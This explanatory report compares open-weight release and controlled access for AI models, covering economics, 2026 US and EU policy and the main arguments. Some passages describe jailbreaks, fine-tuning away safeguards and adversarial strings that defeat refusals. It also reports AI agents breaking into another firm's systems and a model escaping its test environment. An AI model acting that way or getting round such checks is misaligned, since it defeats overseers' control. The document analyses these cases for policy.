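# Open Release and Controlled Access to AI Models: Effects on Downstream Innovation and Misuse

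## Open release, controlled access and the options between them

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output improves. Running the model means putting a user's text through a long series of multiplications and additions using the weights, which stay fixed. The software that does this arithmetic is fairly standard, and most of the difference in quality between models comes from their weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

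A developer with a finished model has to decide who gets its weights. It can publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Or it can offer controlled access, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people send requests to the model, so it can screen the requests, log them and cut users off. Several arrangements lie in between, and many developers use more than one.

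Open release and controlled access can both serve uses that the developer expects. They differ in how they handle unexpected uses, such as a biologist retraining the model on protein data or a fraudster trying a scheme that no filter anticipates. The debate is therefore about whether the form of access changes how much unforeseen useful work follows, and whether it changes how much harm follows. Advocates of open release think it greatly increases useful work and adds little harm. Advocates of controlled access worry mostly about the harm. A third camp holds that both effects depend on the model and on what people can already get elsewhere.

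### What each form of access lets a user do

Hosted chat is the most familiar form. The user types into a web page or an app, the provider's servers do the computing, and the provider can place its own instructions and filters between the person and the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that such hidden layers can skew a user's idea of what the model itself can do. They also note that a good interface removes the need for technical skill, which helps subject experts and unskilled wrongdoers alike. (Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and so has a stake in them. The co-authors include people from the Center for AI Safety and Stanford.)

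An API, which lets other software send requests to a hosted model, gives programmers more freedom. A firm can write its own standing instructions, supply its own documents, call the model thousands of times an hour and sell the result as a product. It usually pays by the token, a fragment of a word. The provider still sees every request and can close the account or retire the model version the product depends on.

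Some providers also offer fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, through the API. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private variant on its own machines. The customer can then call that variant but never holds the weights. Fine-tuning this way changes the model's behaviour, but only by the methods the provider offers. Customers generally cannot merge two models, remove parts of one or study its internal activity.

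Vetted access limits who may use a model rather than what they may do with it, so a provider can combine it with any of the forms above. It is often the first step of a staged release, in which access widens over time. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not think this should become the long-term default.

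Users who download a model's weights can run it offline and in private, fine-tune it on any data, and be sure that their copy will not change. Solaiman and colleagues list these benefits alongside the corresponding risk that a malicious user can run and adapt the model without being monitored.

Full release adds the training data and the code. Others can then trace a behaviour back to the text that produced it, or repeat the training with changes. They can also reuse the data in other projects. The Pile, a public text collection of 1,346 gigabytes, has been used in many later datasets and models, including Meta's LLaMA.

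| Form of access | Who can run it | Who can inspect it | Who can alter it | Who can monitor use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | Anyone the provider admits, on its servers | Provider; users see only outputs | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| API | Programmers with an account, and their customers | Provider; users see only outputs | Provider; programmers can add instructions and software around the model | Provider, and each programmer for their own product | Provider |
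| Fine-tuning through an API | As for the API | Provider | Customers, within the provider's limits | Provider, including the training examples | Provider |
| Vetted access | Approved organisations | Provider, plus testers where the terms allow | Depends on the terms | Provider, under the agreed terms | Provider |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware, or with an account at a hosting firm | Anyone, for the weights; only the developer for unpublished data | Anyone | Whoever runs that copy | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
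| Full release | As for downloadable weights | Anyone, including data and code | Anyone, including by retraining | Whoever runs that copy | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |

Down most of the table, the user's powers grow gradually, but the last two columns change all at once between vetted access and downloadable weights. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 illustrates the controlled side of that line. The federal government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of a model called Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ultimately led to the takedown of both models. The restriction has since ended and the models are back. They could be withdrawn and restored because one company held the weights. A letter could not have withdrawn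 weights already downloaded to thousands of private disks. The episode can be read as a safeguard working or as a warning to anyone who builds on a hosted model.

### Running a model that anyone can download

People who are allowed to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. It takes 810 gigabytes of memory at the original two bytes per weight, or 405 gigabytes at one byte. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the one-byte version needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about $25,000 each, those chips would cost roughly $200,000, before servers or electricity. For DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, the same researchers estimated that the chips would cost $256,000. DeepSeek's own API then charged $1.10 per million tokens of output, so $256,000 would have bought about 230 billion tokens.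 A much smaller model, a compressed relative of DeepSeek's reasoning model with 8 billion weights, ran on a personal computer.

Most people who want a large open-weight model therefore have someone else run it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish local hosting, on the user's own hardware; self-hosting, which also covers rented cloud machines that the user manages; and managed hosting, where another organisation runs everything. Users of managed hosting are in much the same position as any API customer. The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, wants American labs to publish more weights. Its October 2026 brief, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as firms that can serve large open-weight models, and argues that competition among hosts pushes prices toward the bare cost of computing.

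This overlap makes the effects on both misuse and innovation harder to judge. A host can log requests, filter them and ban accounts, so some use of open-weight models may be monitored. But the developer does not control how strictly the host does this, and a banned user can try another host or rent a machine. A product that runs on a hosted open-weight model may have needed only what a closed API would also have allowed. In that case, the product is evidence for the value of low prices, which open release may well have caused, but weak evidence for the value of being able to inspect or alter the weights.

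### Open-weight and open-source

Developers and journalists often call any downloadable model "open-source". The term comes from software, where it describes public source code that anyone may use, modify and redistribute without restriction. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes how far usage has moved from that meaning. Strict definitions forbid any limit on use and may also require release of the training data. Singapore's framework for generative AI calls for everything needed to retrain the model from scratch. Industry developers tend to apply the term to models with weights published under a fairly permissive licence, even one that limits commercial use, as with Llama and Mistral Large.

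The distinction matters for research because outsiders who have a model's weights but not its training data can change what the model does but can seldom tell why it does it. It also matters for law, because a licence can forbid some uses but cannot technically prevent them, so it will keep a bank from breaking the terms but do little to stop a criminal. "Open-weight" is the safer term for most of the models in dispute because it means only that the weights are public.

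Qiu and colleagues also propose a way to analyze which models end up open. They place every release on a scale, ω, from 0 (the developer releases nothing) to 1 (everything is public, with no restrictions). A specialist firm that wants to raise a model's performance from α₀ to α₁ pays (α₁ − α₀)²/ω, plus running costs that grow with ω because the firm must supply its own computing. As ω approaches zero, the cost of adaptation grows without limit. They assume that openness makes adaptation cheaper, so the formula is not evidence for that claim.

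Another result is that, without regulation, a developer with a strong model tends to keep it closed because customers will pay for it as it stands. A developer with a weaker model may gain by partly opening it, so that specialists improve it and the two share a larger revenue. Google, for example, fits this pattern, having published less capable open models alongside its stronger closed ones.

If developers mostly publish their weaker models, differences in the number of inventions or crimes involving open and closed models could reflect how capable the models are as well as how they were released. The differences in monitoring shown in the table make comparison harder still, because providers hold logs of what their users do and choose what to publish, while nobody holds logs of how private copies are used. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that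 systematic data on frequency and severity remained limited even for harms that are clearly happening, such as scams and fake intimate images.

### The position at the end of 2026

The strongest models are closed and made by American companies. The best open-weight models are largely Chinese and some months behind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there is a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). For any national rule on open weights, many of the relevant developers are therefore abroad.

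*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a January 2025 US rule that would have controlled the export of certain closed weights but exempted published ones. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

The present arrangement rests on Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework around it. Developers of models above a threshold could give the government access for up to 30 days before release to other "trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with the government. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing. It does not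 mention open weights, but its sequence of release to the government, then partners, then presumably everyone suits a hosted model far better than weights that everyone can download on the same day.

The administration finished the framework in August and kept it private, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public has only second-hand accounts of how it treats open models, and they do not quite match. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the vetting would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as one for models from US companies. Axios reported a clause saying that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release, which by itself would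 still allow testing before release. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know.

People also disagree about how voluntary the system is for closed models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning advocacy group Center for American Progress, calls it voluntary "in name only", and the GPT-5.6 and Fable episodes partly support that view. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six firms, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none has passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. To be effective, a block on an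 open-weight model would have to come before its weights are published.

In August, Axios described policy on Chinese models as "far from resolved". Officials had considered making US hosts of Chinese models liable for breaches and restricting access through trade blacklists. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Some critics want the federal risk review to cover open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* concedes that some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved closed models, but cites researchers' findings that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot, also escaped its test environment.

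In the European Union, the AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, which the European Commission's AI Office has enforced since 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists these duties as technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content and, for the most advanced models, risk reduction. Article 53 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lifts the documentation duties for open-source models if the weights are public and the licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, but it keeps the copyright policy and the training summary. Qiu and colleagues add that a provider who charges for the model loses this exemption. The exemption also excludes any model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which it presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.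 An open-weight model with a restrictive licence may therefore get no exemption, and the largest open models will get none under any licence.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. An order to restrict access can end the use of a hosted model in Europe within hours. If the model is open-weight, the order can apply to the developer, the download sites and the hosting firms, but copies already on private machines will keep working.

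## The case for open release

Advocates of open release argue that a general technology, such as computing or a large AI model, has more uses than its maker can foresee, and that many of the best uses depend on knowledge the maker lacks. If outsiders must ask permission before they try something, the maker will reject some good ideas because it doesn't see their value, and many people will never ask. Advocates conclude that a technology does the most good when people can use it without permission.

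### Why outsiders find uses that makers miss

An early version of this argument comes from the design of computer networks. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that sends a file from one computer to another. The network can check each packet for errors, but a bad disk or a software fault at either end can also damage the file, so the program still has to compare the file that arrives with the original. Given that comparison, the network's own checks save some repeat transmissions but add no certainty. Programmers at MIT relied on a network's checks, and one machine along the route corrupted parts of an operating system's source code by swapping pairs of bytes.

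Some network features help one use and hurt another. Resending damaged packets helps file transfers, but the delays disrupt live phone calls, where a moment of noise would be better. Designers often have to specify a network before they know what will run on it. Saltzer and colleagues advise them to resist adding features to "help" users and to leave such choices to whoever writes the programs at each end.

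Saltzer and colleagues called this a guideline, "not an absolute rule", but legal scholars later built a general case for open networks on it. It carries over fairly naturally to AI, where it suggests publishing the general ability and letting the people who deploy it decide what it needs. But Saltzer and colleagues also write that a network may have to encrypt all its traffic to stop a misbehaving user from deliberately leaking information. Leaving checks to users works for file errors, because people who send files want them intact, but a fraudster has no such reason to install a fraud filter.

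The end-to-end argument gives makers a reason to leave room for other people's ideas, but it doesn't explain why those ideas would be any good. Von Hippel (2005) suggests a reason in *Democratizing Innovation*. Users know what they need and manufacturers know how to build things, but both kinds of knowledge are "sticky", meaning hard to transfer, so each side works mostly with what it already knows. As a result, manufacturers tend to improve products for familiar needs, while users tend to come up with products that do something new.

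Von Hippel's opening example is windsurfing. In the 1970s, surfers in Hawaii were jumping waves but kept losing their boards in mid-air, until Larry Stanley remembered an experimental board with footstraps. Within a day or two his friends had made their own versions, and manufacturers eventually adopted the surfers' designs. Stanley could have hired a manufacturer, but custom builders prefer to reuse parts and methods they already have, and mass producers want a large market first. Von Hippel also found that users often give their designs away, partly because secrets are hard to keep and partly because other people send back improvements.

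In *The Generative Internet*, Zittrain (2006) defines generativity as a technology's "overall capacity to produce unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". It depends on how much effort the technology saves, how many tasks people can adapt it to, how easy it is to master, and how little price, law or secrecy limits access to it.

Zittrain contrasts the Internet with CompuServe, a subscription network on which the company or its formal partners programmed everything members could do. CompuServe had almost two million subscribers by 1994, but its core functions had hardly changed. The Internet had no gatekeeper. Major software firms were slow to connect Windows PCs to it, and Peter Tattam, who worked in the psychology department of the University of Tasmania, wrote the program that did. Microsoft later included the same function in Windows.

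Downloadable weights are easier to adapt and to use without permission, but a hosted chatbot takes less skill and no special hardware. Zittrain's account also complicates the case for open weights, because he counts Windows as highly generative even though Microsoft kept its code closed. His reason is that anyone could write Windows programs and PC owners could install them without asking. A hosted model could be generative in the same way if its provider accepted nearly everyone.

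Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, whereas a copy of Windows stayed on its owner's machine. The case for releasing weights rather than offering only an API therefore depends on how much developers lose from refusals, price rises, retired versions and being unable to make changes that the provider does not offer.

The Internet Governance Project's *Zittrain's Future of the Internet Reviewed* (2008) objects more broadly that generativity is an outcome of politics, economics and history more than of design, so policymakers cannot simply choose it. Separating the effects of design from those of the other factors requires natural experiments, in which access to a technology changes while the technology stays the same.

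### The best of many attempts

A simple calculation shows why the number of people trying might matter so much. Suppose n developers each independently build one project, whose value is drawn at random from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Most projects are then worth little and a few are worth a lot, with about 63% below 1 and about 2% above 4. Suppose also that everyone can copy the best project, so society cares mostly about its value.

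To find the expected value of the best, line the projects up from worst to best. The worst of n draws has an expected value of 1/n. The exponential distribution has no memory, which means that however high a draw is already known to be, the amount still to come averages 1. The next gap in the line is therefore the smallest of n − 1 fresh draws and averages 1/(n − 1). The gap after that averages 1/(n − 2), and so on up to the last, which averages 1. Adding the gaps gives:

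E[best of n] = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

This comes to about 2.9 for 10 developers and 7.5 for 1,000, although the average project is worth 1 in both cases. Each tenfold increase in the number of developers adds about 2.3, so the gains slow as the number grows.

If a gatekeeper turns away 990 of the 1,000 developers at random, the expected value of the best project falls back to 2.9. If the gatekeeper turns away only 100 at random, it falls from 7.5 to 7.4. But advocates of open release worry about a gatekeeper who rejects whatever looks unfamiliar. Suppose 900 projects are familiar, with values drawn as before, and 100 are unfamiliar. Of the unfamiliar projects, 90 are worthless and the other 10 have values drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 10. The unfamiliar projects are still worth 1 on average, but the best of them has an expected value of 10 × 2.9, or about 29. A gatekeeper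 who rejects all the unfamiliar projects turns away only a tenth of the applicants and is right about 90% of them, but lowers the expected value of the best project from at least 29 to 7.4.

The loss is large because of the assumption that unfamiliar ideas vary more in value than familiar ones. That seems plausible, but the arithmetic is not evidence for it. Developers who copy one another also make fewer than n independent attempts. And if a provider lets anyone open an account and looks only for abuse, it may turn away very few useful projects, so open release would add little to n.

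If harms follow the same distribution, the same sum gives the expected severity of the worst misuse. Increasing the number of malicious users from 10 to 1,000 raises it from 2.9 to 7.5. If the most damaging schemes are also unanticipated, a gatekeeper who rejects unfamiliar uses will block them as well as the best inventions.

Malicious users are presumably a minority. If they are 10 of the 1,000, the expected worst harm is 2.9, while the expected best project among the other 990 is still about 7.5. But if harms are typically about two and a half times as large as benefits, the two are about equal. Harms also add up in a way that competing inventions may not, since society suffers from all ten frauds but needs only the best of ten designs for a tool. The argument therefore favours open release only with a further premise, such as that harmful users are few, that their schemes are limited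 in scale, or that defenders can copy good ideas as fast as attackers copy bad ones.

### Why prices miss some of the value

A gatekeeper who only wants to be paid can still block a valuable project, because such projects often cannot cover their costs. The law professors Mark Lemley and Brett Frischmann explain in *Spillovers* (2007) that the social value of innovations already far exceeds what innovators earn from them. They are responding to the many economists who, following Harold Demsetz, have seen property rights as a way to give owners a reason to work by letting them capture the benefits their work confers on others. Lemley and Frischmann argue that innovators need enough reward to get the work done, but not the whole benefit.

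Charging for access can prevent worthwhile uses, especially when buyers use a product to make something else. Suppose a group wants to adapt a model to a language with few speakers. The result would be worth 10 to the public, but the group could collect only 1, and access costs 2. The group will not buy access, and the seller will never learn what the public lost. Frischmann (2009), in *Spillovers Theory and Its Conceptual Boundaries*, argues that prices are a poor guide to demand in such cases, and that property rights can leave too few people making decisions. If the developer published the weights, the group would not have to pay for access, though it would still have to pay for computing.

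These benefits are also hard to count. They may be so diffuse and so small for each person that the people who gain do not notice them, according to a passage from Frischmann's book on infrastructure quoted in the Quello Center's *The Internet as Spillover-Rich Infrastructure*. This helps explain why advocates rely so heavily on theory and historical examples, and it makes their claim difficult to disprove.

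The theory does not settle how much reward is enough. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon has since given away at least one model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), which favours openness, cites a Mozilla estimate that open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. In a similar dispute over the Internet, *Innovation Spillovers and the Dirt Road Fallacy* challenged the assumption that innovation at the edges of a network is worth more than innovation in its core. If open release reduced spending on models, outsiders would have less to build on.

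### The open-weights letter of 2026

Much of the AI industry endorsed a version of these arguments in the summer of 2026. In July the Chinese firm Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and US officials responded by suggesting sanctions and, according to RedMonk, a ban on American companies using Chinese models. An open letter followed on 24 July. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet, and asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

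The 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed models, joined over the following weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic. Anthropic published its own position three days after the letter and said that it had never advocated a ban on open weights (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

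Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X, writing, "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that it gains from every additional model that creates demand for them. Lü Qian (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*) that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and the businesses around them. Microsoft rents out computing to run them, and Andreessen Horowitz backs start-ups that could not afford to train their own. The length of the list is therefore better evidence of how many firms would profit from open weights than of whether the argument is right.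 Anthropic's absence is no better as evidence, since it sells closed models.

The letter also defends distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. US officials accuse Moonshot of doing this covertly and on a large scale. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whose newsletter *Interconnects* signed the letter, thinks people overstate how much distillation contributes. If he is right, developers of open models are making advances of their own and rely less than people assume on work that closed labs paid for.

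Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who also invests in start-ups, made a related case in 2024 while opposing a safety bill in California. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Regulating applications works best when the regulator can find whoever builds them, which is easier with a hospital supplier than with an anonymous criminal.

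### Power, independence and scrutiny

Some arguments for open release, including one about power, would hold even if it produced no surprising inventions. If a few companies control the most capable models, they decide who may use them and for what, and one company's failure affects everyone who depends on it. The letter's signatories call such models "single points of failure". Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has published many models, supported the letter, arguing that openness keeps power from becoming concentrated.

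Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders more control over how it is used than over how it is designed. The Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there. Their developers' decisions about training data and refusals become the defaults for many products.

Independence matters most to businesses. A company with its own copy of a model can keep using it after a takedown like that of Claude Fable 5, and can keep any improvements it makes. The letter's signatories describe this as freedom from being "locked into a single provider". But the company still depends on the developer for the next version. RedMonk notes that Meta moved from its open-weight Llama models to a closed one, Muse Spark, and that Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than its predecessor.

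Supporters of open release argue that if more people can examine a model, they will find more of its faults. Researchers who have the weights can test the model without a provider's hidden instructions and filters, study its internals and try out fixes. They can also use it for work that a provider's filters would block, as Hugging Face did when it investigated a break-in. The letter's signatories compare this scrutiny to that of open-source software, whose users have long found and fixed one another's bugs.

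The comparison is weaker for AI models in two ways. First, programmers can read source code line by line, but they can learn little from billions of weights without further experiments. Second, a fix protects only the people who install it. Honest users of a faulty program or model want the corrected version, but someone who has found a way to make the old model write malware will keep it. The letter acknowledges that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse" once the weights are public.

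## The case for controlled access

Advocates of controlled access also expect outsiders to find uses that a developer would miss. They argue that people can find most of these uses through a hosted service, while the provider watches for misuse, repairs faults and cuts off anyone who causes harm. A developer that publishes its weights can't do any of this for downloaded copies.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that openness has brought substantial net benefits to most software and AI development so far. But they argue that some future models will be dangerous enough for the risks of open release to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should keep those models closed, at least at first.

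### Lending a tool without its design

Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that a file of model weights is both information, which people can copy and alter, and a tool, which people can use to write an essay or sort messages. Publishing the file gives people both. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the tool without giving them enough information to rebuild it.

Some controls govern who may use the model and for what. The developer can train these into the model or build them into the procedure for getting access. Other controls stop users from modifying or reproducing the model. Without these, a user could retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

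Shevlane doubts that a developer can publish enough detail for the good uses of a model but not the harmful ones. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. People could not use the model at all unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

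Shevlane's main early example of controlled access is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API in 2020. OpenAI's motives were partly commercial, but it also feared that people would use a published model to do harm, such as mass-producing disinformation. It treated some uses, such as extracting keywords, as generally safe and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

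OpenAI also wanted to stop outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, though it would probably have allowed a bot that answered only mathematics questions. Its caution discouraged them from trying one of the most valuable ideas in the field. In 2022 OpenAI launched its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, which became the best-known use of the technology.

Shevlane expects better interfaces to recover some of what users lose. Customers could fine-tune a model on the provider's machines, and researchers could send in an analysis program for the provider to run on the private weights. It is uncertain how much users would still lose. Atkinson (2025), a former lawyer at Ai2, an institute that publishes open models, finds "scant empirical evidence" in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open generative models benefit society more than proprietary ones. But evidence would also be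 scant if the benefits were large and thinly spread.

### The value of being able to change course

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what a developer can still do after launching a hosted model: update its filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down. None of these works on downloaded weights, and supporters of open models mostly concede this. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* grants that open models "may be impossible to withdraw" if someone discovers a dangerous ability after release.

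The ability to withdraw a model matters more when the developer knows less about it. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Cirrone (2026) reports in *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said engineers don't always know everything their models can do.

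A rough calculation shows how much the option might be worth. Suppose a published model would bring 10 units of benefit a month for two years, and a hosted version only 8, because some users need the weights. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and does harm worth h a month. The developer needs two months to find this out. It then withdraws the hosted version, but it can do nothing about a published one. The expected totals are:

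Published: 24 × (10 − 0.05h) = 240 − 1.2h

Hosted: 0.95 × 24 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 × (8 − h) = 183.2 − 0.1h

Hosting is better if h is more than about 52, or roughly five times the monthly benefit. Publishing is probably better for a model whose worst plausible misuse is a flood of spam, but hosting is much better for one that might help start a pandemic, even if the odds are far lower than 5%. However, if another developer publishes an equally capable model within the first two months, withdrawal comes too late to prevent anything, and hosting has only deprived users of part of the benefit.

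A developer that hosts a model can also publish its weights later, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, builds on this by proposing monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting of defenders as stages on the way to publication. Each stage would widen access only when the evidence supported it, and a model too risky to publish today might become safe to publish as defences improved.

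### The closed labs' positions in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States, and he thinks whether they publish their weights is irrelevant to that danger. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights matter more to this second danger because developers can do little to safeguard or monitor published models and can never withdraw them.

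Amodei would require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt weaker ones. He rejects the open-weights letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman argues that controlled access gives defenders a head start, and explains that in 2026 OpenAI began releasing its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders so that they could find and fix flaws first. Other companies have since released open-weight models with similar abilities only a few months later. On this view, control needs to last only long enough for defenders to fix the flaws, and doesn't have to keep a capability from attackers permanently.

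Both companies sell API access. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still depend on the closed-model business, and Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, adds that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using open models and acknowledges that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition. But mandatory testing could also favour them. If the same model passed when offered through an API but failed when offered for download, the rule would leave API sellers with less competition, whatever its merits for safety.

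### What each control can stop

Suppose someone wants to use a hosted model to break into companies' computers. The provider has several chances to stop them.

Controlled access can begin with an identity check. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of cyber tools for approved defenders. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government asked for customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6. Such checks deter people who need to stay anonymous and make it harder for banned users to return. They do little against a stolen account or a genuine employee with bad intentions, and they are weaker still if approved users receive the weights. Meta approved researchers one by one for its first LLaMA model, and the weights leaked about a week later.

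If the attacker gets an account, the model may still refuse to help, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests. This works fairly well on people who ask plainly, but others try a "jailbreak", a prompt that disguises the request, for instance as fiction. Someone who has the weights can more reliably get around the safeguards by fine-tuning the model to remove them. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no method reliably prevented this. They also describe an experiment in which researchers used two open models to find strings of text that defeated refusals. The strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude, so a developer that guards its own weights is still partly exposed by other developers' releases.

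Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers. Customers of a hosted model can't switch them off, so they can catch a disguised request that the model would have answered, but someone running a downloaded model can leave them out. Even on a hosted service, the text a filter checks often doesn't reveal the user's purpose, and an attacker can split a job into steps that each look harmless.

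Logging helps the provider detect misuse split across many requests, because it can examine them together. It is also the control best suited to misuse that nobody foresaw, since an investigator can discover a new scheme in the records, while a filter can block only what someone anticipated. The provider can also inspect the data that customers upload for fine-tuning. However, logs often reveal a problem only after the model has answered, and an attacker looking for one critical vulnerability may need only one good answer. If the request came through another company's product, the provider may not know who wrote it.

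Once a provider identifies an attacker, it can close the account. It can also set quotas to limit how much any account can do before anyone notices misuse. A ban works best on people who have no alternative. Others can open a new account, change providers or download an open-weight model, so the number of bans a provider reports is a poor measure of how much harm it prevented.

The last control is the ability to correct a model after release. A provider can retrain its model, tighten a filter or remove an ability for every customer at once, whereas attackers can keep the old version of a published model. But the provider must first notice the fault. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Greg Brockman admits that this showed OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’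 cyber skills* adds that at the end of that month OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. In this case the developer lost control of its own models, which supports the point in the open-weights letter that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail".

Providers combine these controls, hoping that one will catch misuse that another misses. This works less well when a single attack can defeat several of them. For example, an attacker who steals a vetted defender's account gets past the identity check and may also get a model that refuses fewer requests.

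### Paying for the next model

Controlled access also gives a developer something to sell. Training a leading model costs a great deal before any customer pays, while copying its weights costs almost nothing. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train its largest Llama 2 model, and that answering a 750-word prompt cost at most six cents. The sums at the frontier are now far larger. Brockman has spoken of supercomputers that need hundreds of billions of dollars in capital, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁布罗克曼：AI“减速”应聚焦前沿模型* (2026). (He was arguing that any slowdown in AI should target these and spare open-source models and hobby projects.)

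If a developer publishes a model's weights, hosting firms that paid nothing to train it can undercut the developer. A developer that expects this may spend less on its next model, so restricting access could lead to more innovation later.

The usual reply is that firms can give a model away and earn money from something else, such as cloud services, chips or subscriptions. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Brockman called them "complementary to the other products that we release" (Fortune, 2025). *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) tests how well this outside income explains what developers do. It uses data from Hugging Face and model documentation to estimate an economic model in which developers choose how open to be and other firms then choose what to build on.

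Jamison and Yu found that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that developers accept the loss because outside users teach them how to improve later models, which then attract more users. But they assume that developers choose openness sensibly, and they attribute whatever short-run benefits can't explain to long-run benefits. If some firms are misjudging the market, the estimate would include those firms' mistakes as expected future gains.

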